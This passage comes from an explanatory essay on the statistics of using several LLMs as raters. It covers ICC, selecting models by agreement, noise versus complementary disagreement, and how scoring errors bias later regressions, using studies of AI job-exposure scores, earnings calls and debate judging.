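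A measure of difficulty from outside the group avoids this circularity. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the 100 people disagreed. If the nine models' errors had been independent, their vote would have been right on about 94% of the pairs instead of 72%. Difficulty explained only 7% of this gap, or 14% with a finer division of the items, but human disagreement may miss some of what makes a question hard for an LLM. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty with their open models, and the error correlation among the leading models stayed at 0.47 after they adjusted for it. But the errors of leading and open models correlated at only 0.07, so questions that were hard for the open models were barely harder for the leading ones, and the adjustment could hardly have changed the result.

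Numerical scores have an advantage here because their errors have a direction. If a confusing essay only makes every model less accurate, some will score it too high and others too low, and averaging will remove much of the error. Averaging fails only when most models err in the same direction. A researcher can check for this by having several people score a sample of the essays, subtracting their mean from each model's scores, and correlating the signed differences. Their mean is less likely than one person's scores to introduce the false shared errors that may have affected the résumé ratings.

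### Choosing models because they agree

Some researchers have no human scores and use agreement itself to decide which models to average. Kuzikov, Shovkoplias and colleagues, in *A Statistical Framework for Consensus-Based Reliability Assessment in Large Language Model Evaluation*, asked 17 models to compare the visible labels on web pages with the names screen readers announce for them. The models rated the similarity of about 14,400 artificial text pairs from −1 for opposite meanings to 1 for identical ones. Kuzikov and colleagues picked nine models that correlated strongly with one another, then three of those for consistency and cost. They report ICCs of 0.977 for the nine and 0.955 for the three, and call both excellent.

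Both values are average-score coefficients. Converted to a single model, they are

$$\frac{0.977}{9 - 8 \times 0.977} = 0.83 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.955}{3 - 2 \times 0.955} = 0.88$$

so the three models agree with one another better than the nine do. Kuzikov and colleagues take the higher coefficient for the nine as confirmation that adding models that agree raises the ICC. It is higher only because it describes the mean of more scores. Their practical conclusion still holds: the mean of the three models is almost as reproducible as the mean of the nine, at a third of the number of requests.

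Even 0.83 and 0.88 don't show how well LLMs in general agree on this task, because the models were selected for their agreement. Suppose that nine of 17 models correlate with one another at 0.83 and all other pairs of models correlate at 0.40. The average over all 136 pairs is then 0.51, which is also the ICC if the models have equal means and spreads. The nine alone would give 0.83. The reported values may also be higher because the text pairs were designed to range from matching to contradictory, and because the calculation left out the 12% to 14% of text pairs with a missing score.

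It was reasonable to remove some of the models, such as a small one that returned usable scores for only 47% of the English pairs and 10% of the Ukrainian ones. GPT-4.1 nano is a harder case. It scored nearly every pair, but its scores differed so much from the consensus that their own average predicted them better. Kuzikov and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may interpret the task differently but recommend excluding it. Without human scores, we can't know whether its interpretation was worse.

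Selecting the models that agree works well if the excluded models are merely erratic, but it can backfire if the selected models share an error. Suppose the truth accounts for 40% of the variance in each of ten models' scores, as in the earlier example. For five of the models, 30% of the variance is error they share and 30% is separate error. For the other five, the remaining 60% is all separate error. Each model on its own correlates with the truth at 0.63.

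| Models averaged | Average correlation between two models | ICC of the mean | Correlation of the mean with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with a shared error | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Five with separate errors | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| All ten | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

A researcher who looks for the five models that agree best will choose the first group and report an ICC of 0.92. The second group's ICC is far lower, but its mean is much closer to the truth. The data from Kuzikov and colleagues don't rule out this situation, so their suggestion that the large models' responses "tend toward the true value" goes beyond the evidence. They also found that models from the same developer agreed no better than models from different developers, and take this as a sign of diversity. But Kohli found nearly the same pattern among models whose errors were strongly correlated.

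Researchers who have reference answers can select models for accuracy and independence instead of agreement. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models and replaced up to two of them. The best replacements made the group's errors more varied and raised the accuracy of its vote by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The removed models ranked among the six most accurate, and the added ones ranked 15th or lower. The gains amount to only one to eleven items out of 1,000, and Li and colleagues chose and tested the groups on the same items, so the gains may not carry over to new ones. Turkmen and colleagues tested their selection method on separate questions, where it reduced the error rate from 17.0% for the most accurate models to 16.3%. Both methods require items with trusted answers, which researchers who select models by agreement are trying to do without.

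## Whether moderate agreement is noise or complementary information

Kuzikov and colleagues selected models because they agreed, which treats disagreement as error. But if two models have an ICC of 0.6, which Koo and Li would call moderate, 40% of the variance in each model's scores is not shared with the other's, and the coefficient doesn't show what that 40% consists of.

Moderate agreement between two models may reflect noise. This reading assumes that both models measure the same quality and that the differences between their scores are unrelated to an item's true value. If so, the researcher should average the scores so that the differences partly cancel out.

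The models may also apply different definitions. One might count any mention of tariffs as political risk, while another counts only a serious threat to the business. If each model follows its own definition fairly well and the researcher wants only one of them, the researcher should choose that definition and write it into the prompt, because an average would mix the definitions.

The models may instead provide complementary information, if the quality has several parts and each model's score reflects a part that the other misses. For example, one model might detect an essay's factual errors while the other assesses its style more accurately. In that case the researcher needs both models, and running one of them more often cannot replace the other.

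A real set of scores can contain some of each. The practical question is how much of the 40% is worth keeping.

### The same scores with three different targets

A small example shows why the ICC can't answer this. Suppose that the two models' scores are

$$A = S + U \qquad\qquad B = S + V$$

where *S* is the part that both scores reflect, and *U* and *V* are the parts specific to each model. The three parts are independent, with variances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and the models have the same average score. The variance of each model's scores is 1, so the ICC is 0.6.

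The next table shows how well the scores correlate with the truth, depending on what the truth is.

| What the researcher wants to measure | Model A | Model B | Mean of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S* alone, so the differences are noise | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| *S* plus the mean of *U* and *V*, so the models complement each other | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| *S* + *U*, so only Model A has the right definition | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

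The mean of the two scores is *S* plus half of *U* and half of *V*, and its variance is 0.6 + (0.4 + 0.4)/4 = 0.8. If the target is *S* alone, the covariance between the target and the mean is 0.6, and their correlation is 0.6 / √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.87. The other entries come from the same kind of calculation.

Averaging raises the correlation from 0.77 to 0.87 if the differences are noise, and from 0.89 to 1.00 if they are complementary, so an improvement from averaging doesn't show which is true. If Model A has the right definition, the averaged scores are worse than Model A's own. Averaging is still safer when the researcher doesn't know which model is right, because picking a model at random would give an average correlation of 0.80.

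The models' scores are identical in all three rows, so no statistic calculated from them alone can show which row applies. The researcher also needs repeated runs, an outside criterion, or several people's scores for the same items.

### What repeated runs can rule out

The random choice of tokens is unrelated to an essay's quality, so run-to-run variation can't be complementary information. Repeated runs at an ordinary temperature therefore set an upper limit on how much of the disagreement could be useful. Subtracting the consistency ICC between models from the ICC over runs of one model leaves the share of variance that is specific to a model but stable across its runs.

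If the ICC over runs in the example were also 0.6, *U* and *V* would consist entirely of run-to-run variation, and the disagreement would be noise. If it were 0.9, up to 30% of the variance could come from different definitions or complementary information. For the ENEM essays, the ICC is 0.91 over runs and 0.72 between models, so the limit is about a fifth of the variance, ignoring leniency.

A difference between models must persist across runs to be complementary information, but persistence isn't sufficient. If a model marks down every essay about football, it will do so in each run, but this won't make its scores more accurate.

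### Comparing the scores with an outside criterion

To find out whether lasting differences are useful, the researcher needs a criterion that doesn't come from the models, such as grades from several teachers or the students' later exam results. An obvious check is to correlate the difference between the two models' scores, *A* − *B*, with the criterion. The correlation is zero if the differences are noise and, in the example, 0.45 if only Model A has the right definition.

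But it is also zero if the models complement each other equally. An essay with a high *U* or a high *V* deserves a better grade, but a high *U* makes *A* − *B* larger and a high *V* makes it smaller, so the two effects cancel out. The check therefore detects only a model whose specific part is worth more than the other's.

With more models, the researcher can avoid this problem. If the average of a large group of other models is close to *S*, subtracting it from Model A's scores leaves roughly *U*. This remainder correlates with the target at 0.35 if *A* and *B* are complementary and at zero if only *S* matters.

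Another test needs only two models. It uses the formula applied earlier to the sentiment scores, by which random error multiplies a measure's correlations by the square root of its reliability. No correlation is higher than 1, so if *U* and *V* are noise, the correlation between the mean of the two scores and anything outside the models can't exceed the square root of the mean's reliability. In the example, the mean has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman–Brown formula, so the limit is 0.87. With complementary models the correlation is 1.00, which is above the limit for noise.

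The criterion usually contains errors too, which lower the limit. If the teachers' grades have a reliability of 0.70, the limit under pure noise is √(0.75 × 0.70), or 0.72, and the correlation for complementary models is √0.70, or 0.84. A researcher who compared 0.84 with the unadjusted limit of 0.87 would wrongly conclude that noise could explain all the disagreement between the models.

We can apply this test to Mukherjee and colleagues' scores for answers in Indian languages. Correcting a correlation for the unreliability of both measures, as in the previous section, is the same as dividing it by the adjusted limit, so a corrected value above 1 would rule out pure noise. The corrected correlations between models and people were 0.83, 0.67 and 0.58, so these data show no sign of complementary information.

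That doesn't show that the models lack complementary information, because shared errors can hide it. If half of *S* in the example were an error that both models make, the mean would correlate with the target at only 0.79, well under the limit, although *U* and *V* would be as useful as before. The opposite mistake is also possible. If the teachers and Model A both overrate long essays, *U* will predict the teachers' grades even though it has nothing to do with quality.

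### One passage, two scores

The Best Buy call is the clearest example of what looks like a difference in definitions. OpenAI's model scored it 0.75 for political risk and Qwen scored it 0.00, while the other models' scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.70. Boustanifar and Mansouri rule out an oversight because the outputs of OpenAI's model and Qwen both mentioned the tariffs.

Chance is an unlikely explanation too, because Qwen gave nearly every call a zero. Still, a model's justification is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may write it to fit a score it has already given rather than to describe how it arrived at that score. A better test would be to put each model's apparent definition into the prompt and check whether the scores then converge.

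Boustanifar and Mansouri also compared the models' justifications for all the calls, measuring how similar they were in meaning on a scale with a maximum of 1. Justifications were most similar for political risk, at 0.73, but the rank correlation between the models' scores was only 0.52. For sentiment, the justifications were slightly less similar, at 0.69, yet the scores correlated at 0.85. Models can thus agree on reasons without agreeing on scores, and vice versa.

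Within a given measure, more similar justifications went with more similar scores. When the justifications were one standard deviation more similar, the spread of the models' scores was at most a quarter of a standard deviation lower. This would be surprising if justifications were unrelated to scores, but it would also happen if each model produced its score first and then generated a justification to fit it.

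Another of their arguments against pure noise doesn't work. They used principal component analysis, which looks for the single weighted combination of the seven models' scores that accounts for the most variance. On average it accounted for 60%, and Boustanifar and Mansouri interpret such a modest share as a sign that the models are not simply noisy measures of the same thing. But suppose that they are, and that every pair of models correlates at *r*. The share is then

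$$\frac{1 + 6r}{7} = \frac{1 + 6 \times 0.52}{7} = 0.59$$

where 0.52 is the average correlation in their study. One common signal plus independent noise would therefore give almost exactly the published result. The models' weights in the combination are more informative. They were nearly equal for sentiment but ranged from 0.20 to 0.45 for integrity, so some models' integrity scores reflected the common signal much more than others did. Even this could mean only that some models are noisier.

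A low ICC is also not enough to show that a concept is unclear, since the specificity ratio had the lowest agreement even though it has an explicit counting rule.

### What "exposure to AI" means

The economist Michelle Yin argues for the definitions reading in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026). Yin and two co-authors had four models rate how exposed occupations are to AI, and the ratings differed widely. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. The models' ratings also differed for advertising managers and chief executives.

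Yin suggests that the moderate agreement may reflect "genuine uncertainty" about the concept rather than statistical noise. Exposure could mean that AI can do part of some tasks, that it can do most tasks, that workers will become more productive, or that jobs will disappear. An accountant might well be highly exposed in one sense but not in another.

The term "exposure" is ambiguous, but it isn't clear that the ambiguity caused the disagreement. All four models received the same scoring rules and task descriptions, which should have settled which of the four meanings to use. The models may have interpreted the rules differently, or they may have agreed on the meaning and disagreed about what AI can do. Using a separate prompt for each meaning would help distinguish these explanations. If the models agreed much better on each separate question than on exposure in general, differing definitions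 would be the right explanation.

Yin and the co-authors also object that the approach is circular, because it uses AI to measure what AI can do. A clearer definition of the concept would not correct this, since a model's ratings might be wrong even if the question were unambiguous.

### When people disagree about the same items

If an item is ambiguous, people should disagree about it too. Researchers who study *human label variation* argue that disagreement between people is often information rather than error. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski asked many people whether one sentence followed from another. Much of the disagreement persisted when they collected more answers and gave people more context, so carelessness or missing information could not explain all of it.

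Averaging people's answers can hide disagreement that matters. For example, two online comments rated for offensiveness from 1 to 5 can both average 3 if everyone gives the first a 3, while half of the people give the second a 1 and the other half give it a 5. A moderator would want to know that the second comment deeply offends half of its readers. Asking more people would make the average more precise but wouldn't remove the split. *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP* (2025) calls for evaluation methods that account for human disagreement.

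This argument applies to LLMs only if models disagree about the same items as people do. When four models split over a comment, the split might reflect a division among readers, or one model might have misread a joke. A researcher can check by correlating the spread of people's scores on each item with the spread of the models' scores. The comparison should be between items with similar average scores. Both spreads shrink near the ends of the scale, where there is little room for disagreement, so they would correlate even if people and models disagreed for unrelated reasons.

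Such a check needs many human scores per item, which few studies have. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera et al., 2025) used a suitable collection of 631 debate speeches, each rated from 1 to 5 by 15 people. Twenty-three models rated the same speeches, but the paper compared them mainly with the average person rather than with the spread of people's ratings.

Some related evidence comes from bioengineering. *BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on multiple-choice questions written by experts. Experts from 17 research groups then reviewed a mix of the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had answered correctly, without being told which were which. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the 20 hard questions but only 5 of the 20 easy ones, often citing ambiguous wording or more than one defensible answer.

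This shows that a flawed question can cause a poor result, and that an official answer is not always a sound criterion. It is only indirect evidence about disagreement between models, because at most 3 of the 21 models got each of the hardest questions right, and the others may well have chosen the same alternative. Questions on which the models were evenly divided would have been more relevant, but the review did not include them.

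### Do analysts and traders disagree about the same calls?

Boustanifar and Mansouri tested the premise for earnings calls. If the models disagree because a call is ambiguous, investors and analysts should disagree more after that call as well. For each call, they put the seven models' scores on a common scale, calculated the spread for each of the thirteen measures, and averaged the results. They then examined whether this average predicted five outcomes:

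| Outcome after the call | Relation to disagreement between models | *t*-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of analysts' earnings forecasts | none found | −1.23 |
| Error of the average forecast | none found | −0.63 |
| Gap between buying and selling prices | none found | −1.03 |
| Trading volume | none found | 0.12 |
| Variability of the share price | none found | 0.69 |

A *t*-statistic would have to be at least about 2 in absolute value to be significant, and three of the five have the opposite sign from the one ambiguity would produce. The result for analysts' forecasts is also fairly precise. Its 95% confidence interval implies that if disagreement between models rises by one standard deviation, the spread of the forecasts rises by at most about 1% of a standard deviation.

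The results for the characteristics of the calls were similar. Models disagreed more about calls with a lot of forward-looking language, which fits the ambiguity explanation, but their disagreement was unrelated to a standard index of difficult writing, and they disagreed less about longer calls. Together, the characteristics of companies and texts, the similarity of the justifications, and the differences between the thirteen measures explained only about 20% of the variation in disagreement.

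This is good evidence that overall disagreement between these models is a poor indicator of how ambiguous a call is to the market, but weaker evidence about disagreement on any single measure. The average includes the specificity ratio, where the models disagreed largely because they invented word totals, and qualities such as respect, which may matter little to traders. If the models' disagreement about uncertainty, for example, did reflect real ambiguity, averaging it with the other twelve measures could have hidden that.

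The analysis also adjusts for how much analysts already disagreed before the call. That makes sense for isolating the effect of the call, but it removes ambiguity that a company has every quarter. Analysts also forecast earnings, so two who disagree about whether a manager sounded evasive may still forecast the same profit.

### Disagreement as a measure of investors' beliefs

Studies that ask models for forecasts have found the opposite. Cheng, Hu and Li (2026), in *When Machines Disagree*, showed six models news headlines about American companies from 2023 and 2024. Each model judged whether the news was good or bad for the share price over the next day, week and month, and gave a score from 0 to 100 and a short explanation.

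One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC was selling its stake in a Saudi joint venture and switching to a licensing partnership. Four models judged this good for the next day's share price, citing benefits such as greater financial flexibility. The models from OpenAI and Google judged it bad because of the lost revenue. In their forecasts for the next month, those two switched to good, Mistral's model switched from good to bad, and the other three answered "unknown".

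A one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement between the models was associated with 4.64% higher abnormal trading volume the next day and returns that were 0.12 percentage points lower over the rest of the week. An older theory of disagreement between investors predicts this. Pessimists often can't easily bet against a share, so optimists set its price, which later falls.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects "systematic differences in causal reasoning rather than noise". They extracted chains of cause and effect from the models' explanations and found that models with different verdicts cited different causes and effects. However, the prompt asked for the explanation after the verdict and score. A model that had picked "good" at random would still have explained why the news was good, so random verdicts would also come with different causal reasoning. Their finding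 that the models have recognisable styles of reasoning is better evidence against pure chance, because random errors would not form a stable style.

It is also unclear whether the models' disagreement measures what investors believe. Hwang (2026), in *Discussion of "When Machines Disagree"*, recommends comparing it with established measures, such as the spread of analysts' forecasts and disagreement on social media. *Machine Forecast Disagreement*, which predates this work on LLMs, represented investors with different machine-learning models that forecast returns from the same data. The spread of the models' forecasts was in line with the disagreement among analysts.

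The disagreement between LLMs might even predict trading without containing any information about the news. Many investors now consult chatbots, and if one chatbot recommends a share while another advises against it, their users may trade with each other even if the advice is arbitrary. Cheng and colleagues found that the link between disagreement and later returns was 67% weaker while ChatGPT was out of service. This result fits better with chatbots influencing their users than with disagreement merely reflecting ambiguous news, because an outage would not make the news less ambiguous.

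Cheng and colleagues kept ChatGPT's answers in their measure of disagreement even during outages, when investors could not use it. Hwang would instead recalculate the disagreement from the other five models to see whether the advice that was still available differed less.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Boustanifar and Mansouri's models described a fixed text, while Cheng and colleagues' models predicted an unknown future, which well-informed people can reasonably disagree about. The companies also differed. The effect on returns was stronger for companies that investors have little information about, whereas the earnings calls all came from large companies that many analysts follow.

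Boustanifar and Mansouri mention two other studies that use disagreement to measure beliefs. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026) use the spread of LLM forecasts. Bhagwat, Cookson, Dim and Niessner (2026) assign an LLM 216 personas, based on investors' demographics and political views, and ask each one whether to buy, hold or sell after a headline. Oh (2026), in *Discussion of Bhagwat, Cookson, Dim, and Niessner (2026)*, reports that disagreement among these personas predicts abnormal trading volume on the same day and the next.

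Oh's main objection is that the study tests two hypotheses at once: that different kinds of investors interpret news differently, and that the LLM imitates those investors faithfully. Research on LLM personas has found that they often stereotype the groups they imitate. The study also provides little evidence about why different models disagree, because the differences it measures come from instructions that the researchers wrote to produce them.

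None of these market studies directly tests for complementary information. They measure how far apart the models' scores are, while complementary information depends on which model's score is higher. In the example with *S*, *U* and *V*, if the parts are normally distributed, the size of the gap between *A* and *B* is unrelated to the target in all three rows, even when the models complement each other perfectly. Boustanifar and Mansouri's result therefore counts against the idea that models disagree about ambiguous calls, but it doesn't show whether combining their scores would measure, say, political risk more accurately.

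### Gains from combining judges

Studies that combine models and compare the result with a criterion come closer to testing whether moderate agreement is noise or complementary information. Sternlicht and colleagues combined the ratings within each of two groups of debate judges and compared the results with the average of the 15 human ratings. Combining three weak judges, GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, improved the rank correlation with the human average by 5 points. Combining the strong judges had no effect.

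Noise and complementary information could each explain the gain for the weak judges, as in the example. It is more informative that combining the strong judges did not help, as it should have if each had noticed something about the speeches that mattered to people and that the others missed. Either their ratings were already very similar, or they differed from people's ratings in mostly the same ways.

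There is some evidence that the strong judges shared a bias. They generally gave lower scores than people did, particularly to computer-generated speeches. The largest Qwen model gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. Its scores for human speeches were close to people's, so general strictness does not fully explain the gap, and averaging its scores with those of similar judges would not correct the bias.

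Votes on the bioengineering questions brought only small gains. Ye and colleagues removed the questions that the reviewers had criticised and calculated the results for the remaining 359:

| Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 90.0% |
| Vote of the three most accurate | 90.0% |
| Vote of the five most accurate | 91.1% |
| Vote of the seven most accurate | 91.1% |
| Best possible group of five | 92.5% |

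The most accurate models tended to fail on the same questions, which limited how many errors a vote could correct. The best group of five did better and included Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model that was far less accurate than the others. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models can sometimes contribute complementary votes.

This is possible, but the evidence is slight. The best group answered only about nine more questions correctly than the best single model. Ye and colleagues, like Li and colleagues, tested the winning group on the same questions they had used to pick it. With 20,349 ways to choose five models out of 21, that group may include a weak model because it happened to guess right on a few close votes. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result an upper bound.

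Counting the questions that at least one model answered correctly would be just as misleading. For 358 of the 359 questions, at least one of the 21 models was right, but this is weak evidence that their combined knowledge covers almost the whole exam. Each question had four options, so even ten models guessing at random would include at least one correct answer 94% of the time. To check whether the small Qwen model has knowledge that the larger ones lack, Ye and colleagues could choose the best group on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

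## What disagreement between models does to later findings

Researchers usually collect scores to use in a later analysis. An economist who has rated jobs for exposure to AI wants to know whether employment fell in the most exposed ones, and a finance researcher who has scored earnings calls wants to know whether share prices responded. Errors in the scores carry over into these results. Researchers can use the ICC to predict how random errors will affect the results, but other kinds of error can distort them more.

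### How random error flattens a slope

Suppose that an outcome *y* depends on a quality *T*, so that *y* = β*T* + *u*, where *u* stands for everything else that affects the outcome. The researcher can't observe *T* and uses a model's score instead, *X* = *T* + *e*. A regression estimates the slope by dividing the covariance of *X* and *y* by the variance of *X*. If the error *e* is unrelated to both *T* and *u*, it adds nothing to the covariance but does add to the variance:

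$$\text{estimated slope} = \frac{\text{cov}(X, y)}{\text{var}(X)} = \beta\,\frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(e)} = \beta \times \text{reliability}$$

With a reliability of 0.52, a true slope of 1 appears as 0.52. This effect, called *attenuation*, arises because the items with the highest scores tend to have positive errors. Their true values are less extreme than their scores, so their outcomes differ less from the average than the scores suggest. Scoring more items doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate converges on 0.52. Dividing the estimate by the reliability recovers the true slope.

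Control variables make the problem worse. If a company's size predicts 20% of the variance in the scores, that part must be true variation, because random error is unpredictable. Controlling for size removes that true variation but leaves all of the error, so reliability falls from 0.52 to (0.52 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 0.40. If the score is the outcome instead of the explanatory variable, random error makes the slope less precise but does not shrink it.

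When one model has scored every item, the reliability in the formula is the consistency coefficient, ICC(C,1), because a lenient model adds the same amount to every score, which changes neither the covariance nor the variance. Dividing by ICC(A,1) would overcorrect. For the uncertainty scores in the earnings-call study, ICC(C,1) is 0.55 and ICC(A,1) is 0.21, so the slope would be 2.6 times too large. ICC(A,1) becomes relevant if different models scored different items, because leniency then varies from item to item.

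If one model spreads its scores twice as widely as another, a regression on its scores gives half the slope, even if neither model makes errors. Researchers often avoid this by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation. The slope is then multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so a reliability of 0.52 reduces it to 72% of its true value.

A more lenient model puts more items above a fixed cut-off. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 and the cut-off is 70, a model with an average score of 50 puts 9% of items above it, and a model with an average of 60 puts 25% there. A regression on either set of scores would still give the same slope.

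Counts can be wrong even when a model classifies most items correctly. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 jobs are highly exposed and a model classifies 90% of each group correctly. It misses 10 exposed jobs but wrongly flags 90 others, so it counts 180 exposed jobs instead of 100. *Estimating and Correcting for Misclassification Error in Empirical Textual Research* distinguishes this directional bias, caused by an imbalance between false positives and false negatives, from the attenuation that noise causes.

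### How an estimate can change sign

Random error pulls a slope towards zero but, apart from chance, never past it. For that, the errors must be related to something else in the regression. Without the assumption that they are unrelated, the formula becomes

$$\text{estimated slope} = \frac{\beta\,[\text{var}(T) + \text{cov}(T, e)] + \text{cov}(e, u)}{\text{var}(X)}$$

The first new term, cov(*T*, *e*), measures how errors vary with the item's true value. A model that avoids both ends of the scale overrates weak items and underrates strong ones. If its scores are 0.5*T* plus a little noise, the estimated slope can be nearly twice the true one. Dividing by the reliability would then inflate the estimate further.

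The second, cov(*e*, *u*), concerns errors related to the outcome, and these can reverse the sign. Suppose that exposure to AI reduces employment growth with a slope of −0.2, but that a model overrates jobs in technology companies, which are growing for other reasons. Let *T* and *e* both have a variance of 1, and let the covariance between *e* and *u* be 0.4. The estimated slope is

$$\frac{-0.2 + 0.4}{1 + 1} = +0.1$$

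The reliability is 0.5, so the usual correction doubles the estimate to +0.2. That is the right size with the wrong sign.

The ICC also counts errors that models share as signal. In the earlier example, truth made up 40% of the variance and shared error 30%, so the ICC was 0.70. If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, a true slope of 1 is estimated as 0.40, and dividing by the ICC raises it only to 0.57.

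### Four sets of exposure scores

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) is the clearest warning from labour economics. It replicates the most widely used rubric for exposure to AI, which Eloundou and colleagues introduced in 2023 with GPT-4 as the rater. The rubric rates tasks by whether an LLM, alone or with additional software, could at least halve the time they take without lowering quality.

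According to Northwestern University, the comparison covered GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and the original GPT-4. All four received the same rubric and task descriptions. The paper's abstract mentions only the three frontier models, while other accounts also count GPT-4.

Mean exposure differed between models by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern describes this as a range from 14% to 51% of the average job's tasks. Yin's article for IZA World of Labor gives the same percentages as the share of occupations with high direct exposure, but Northwestern's description fits the abstract better. Northwestern also gives a separate range for the share of occupations at high risk, from 3% with one model to 51% with another.

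Agreement between models was as low as 57%. The abstract gives no ICC, and a percentage can't be converted into one without further assumptions. Suppose that the models only labelled tasks as exposed or not, and that the pair with the lowest agreement labelled 14% and 51% of them as exposed. The difference between those rates would limit their agreement to 63%, and random labelling at the same rates would produce 49%. An agreement of 57% would correspond to an ICC(C,1) of about 0.21 and an ICC(A,1) of about 0.15. The real rubric has four classes, so these figures are only illustrative, but they are consistent with Yin's remark that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate".

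Yin and colleagues then used the scores in a *difference-in-differences* analysis, which compares how outcomes changed over time for more and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the largest coefficient was 2.4 times the smallest. Random error could produce this gap if one model had a reliability of 0.84 and another 0.35. The gap could also arise if one model's scores varied more than another's.

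For counties, the estimate ranged from significantly negative to positive but insignificant, depending on the model. Random error in the scores would not normally reverse a sign, and Yin and colleagues describe the error as non-classical, meaning it violates the assumptions behind attenuation. A plausible explanation is that averaging a county's score over many occupations largely cancels independent errors, but not an error about a whole type of work. If a model overrates office jobs, every county with many offices gets too high a score, and those counties may differ in employment growth for unrelated reasons.

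The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a statistically insignificant positive estimate is compatible with no effect or a small negative one. Yin's article describes the result as employment losses under one model and gains under another, which is a stronger claim than the abstract supports. Northwestern also reports that a companion paper by Yin and Burhan Ogut found that employment estimates shifted by 42% to 93% depending on which AI platform was used to produce the exposure measure.

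Newer models do not always disagree this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) had Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 apply one rubric to 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks. The average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and pairwise agreement statistics ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. This may be partly because the rubric first screened out tasks that are physically infeasible for AI. Each model gave a zero to 43% or 44% of the tasks, and a large group of easy zeros raises agreement. Among tasks that passed the screening, GLM's average was 59.6, compared with about 52 for the other two. The rubric also differs from the one Yin and colleagues used, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the models.

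Even if models agreed perfectly on the labels, the number of exposed workers would still depend on the weight given to tasks that need more than a general AI system. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, combined the ratings of seven open-weight models on a rubric with the same four classes. A task counts as 1 if a general AI system is enough and 0 if AI doesn't help sufficiently. Tasks that would need further software or image recognition get a weight from 0 to 1, usually ½. If a job has 20% of its time in tasks that count as 1 and 40% in tasks that get this weight, its exposure is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 with weights of 0, ½ and 1. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore includes the job only when the weight is 1.

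Mouchel and colleagues adjusted one version of their index to match observed use of Claude. With a weight of ½, this version counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores did, but with a weight of 0 it counted more. They argue that no data can determine the right weight, because it represents how much credit to give for software that doesn't exist yet. A researcher can only state the choice and report the results for other weights.

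### Share prices after the same earnings calls

Boustanifar and Mansouri ran the same regression separately with each model's scores. The outcome was the company's abnormal return on the day of the call and the next trading day. Abnormal return is the part of a share-price change that general market movements don't explain. Each coefficient is the change in that return, in percentage points, when a score rises by one standard deviation. The fourth column gives the number of models with a significant result at the 5% level.

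| Measure | ICC(C,1) | Range of coefficients | Significant models | Older measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.82 | 0.9 to 1.4 | 7 of 7 | 0.3, not significant |
| Uncertainty | 0.55 | −1.1 to −0.4 | 7 of 7 | 0.1, not significant |
| Corporate culture | 0.47 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 6 of 7 | 0.4, significant |
| Climate risk | 0.65 | −0.4 to 0.2 | 1 of 7 | 0.2, not significant |
| Management clarity | 0.36 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 1 of 7 | 0.1, not significant |
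| Specificity ratio | 0.12 | −0.1 to 0.4 | 2 of 7 | 0.2, not significant |

For sentiment and uncertainty, a researcher would reach the same qualitative conclusion with any of the seven models. The models' average uncertainty scores were far apart, but this difference in leniency did not change the conclusion. For climate risk, a researcher would report a significant effect only when using Qwen.

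The ICC alone doesn't predict which conclusions hold, because a strong relationship can still show up when the ICC is mediocre. The models agreed better on climate risk than on uncertainty or corporate culture, yet the coefficients on climate risk differed in sign between models. Climate risk probably had little relation to returns in these calls, so small differences between the scores were enough to change the sign of the estimate.

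The size of an effect can depend on the model even when its sign does not. A joint test rejected the hypothesis that all models gave equal coefficients for sentiment and for uncertainty, but not for corporate culture. Random error doesn't easily explain how much the sentiment coefficients differed. The lowest correlation between two models' sentiment scores was 0.77, so random error should leave a standardized coefficient with at least 77% of its true value. The largest coefficient should then be at most 1.3 times the smallest, apart from chance, but it was about 1.6 times as large. Some models' sentiment scores probably reflect more of what investors react to, or contain errors related to returns.

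Boustanifar and Mansouri conclude that three researchers using different models could report a positive effect, a negative effect and no effect for the same quality. This is true of the point estimates, but no measure had a significant positive coefficient with one model and a significant negative one with another. The study includes 89 of these regressions, and about four would be significant at the 5% level even if none of the measures were related to returns, so the isolated result for climate risk could be a coincidence.

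### Averaging the models or using one as an instrument

Averaging several models' scores reduces attenuation. The slope for the mean of *k* models is the true slope multiplied by ICC(C,k), so with seven models a true slope of 1 would appear as 0.97 for sentiment and 0.49 for the specificity ratio, if the errors are independent.

Averaging scores across models can increase the bias in the estimated slope if the models share an error related to the outcome. In the example with the reversed sign, suppose that all the models share half of the error variance, and that only this half is related to employment growth. Averaging an unlimited number of models removes the other half, which reduces the variance of the score from 2 to 1.5. The estimated slope rises from +0.10 to +0.13, further from the true −0.2.

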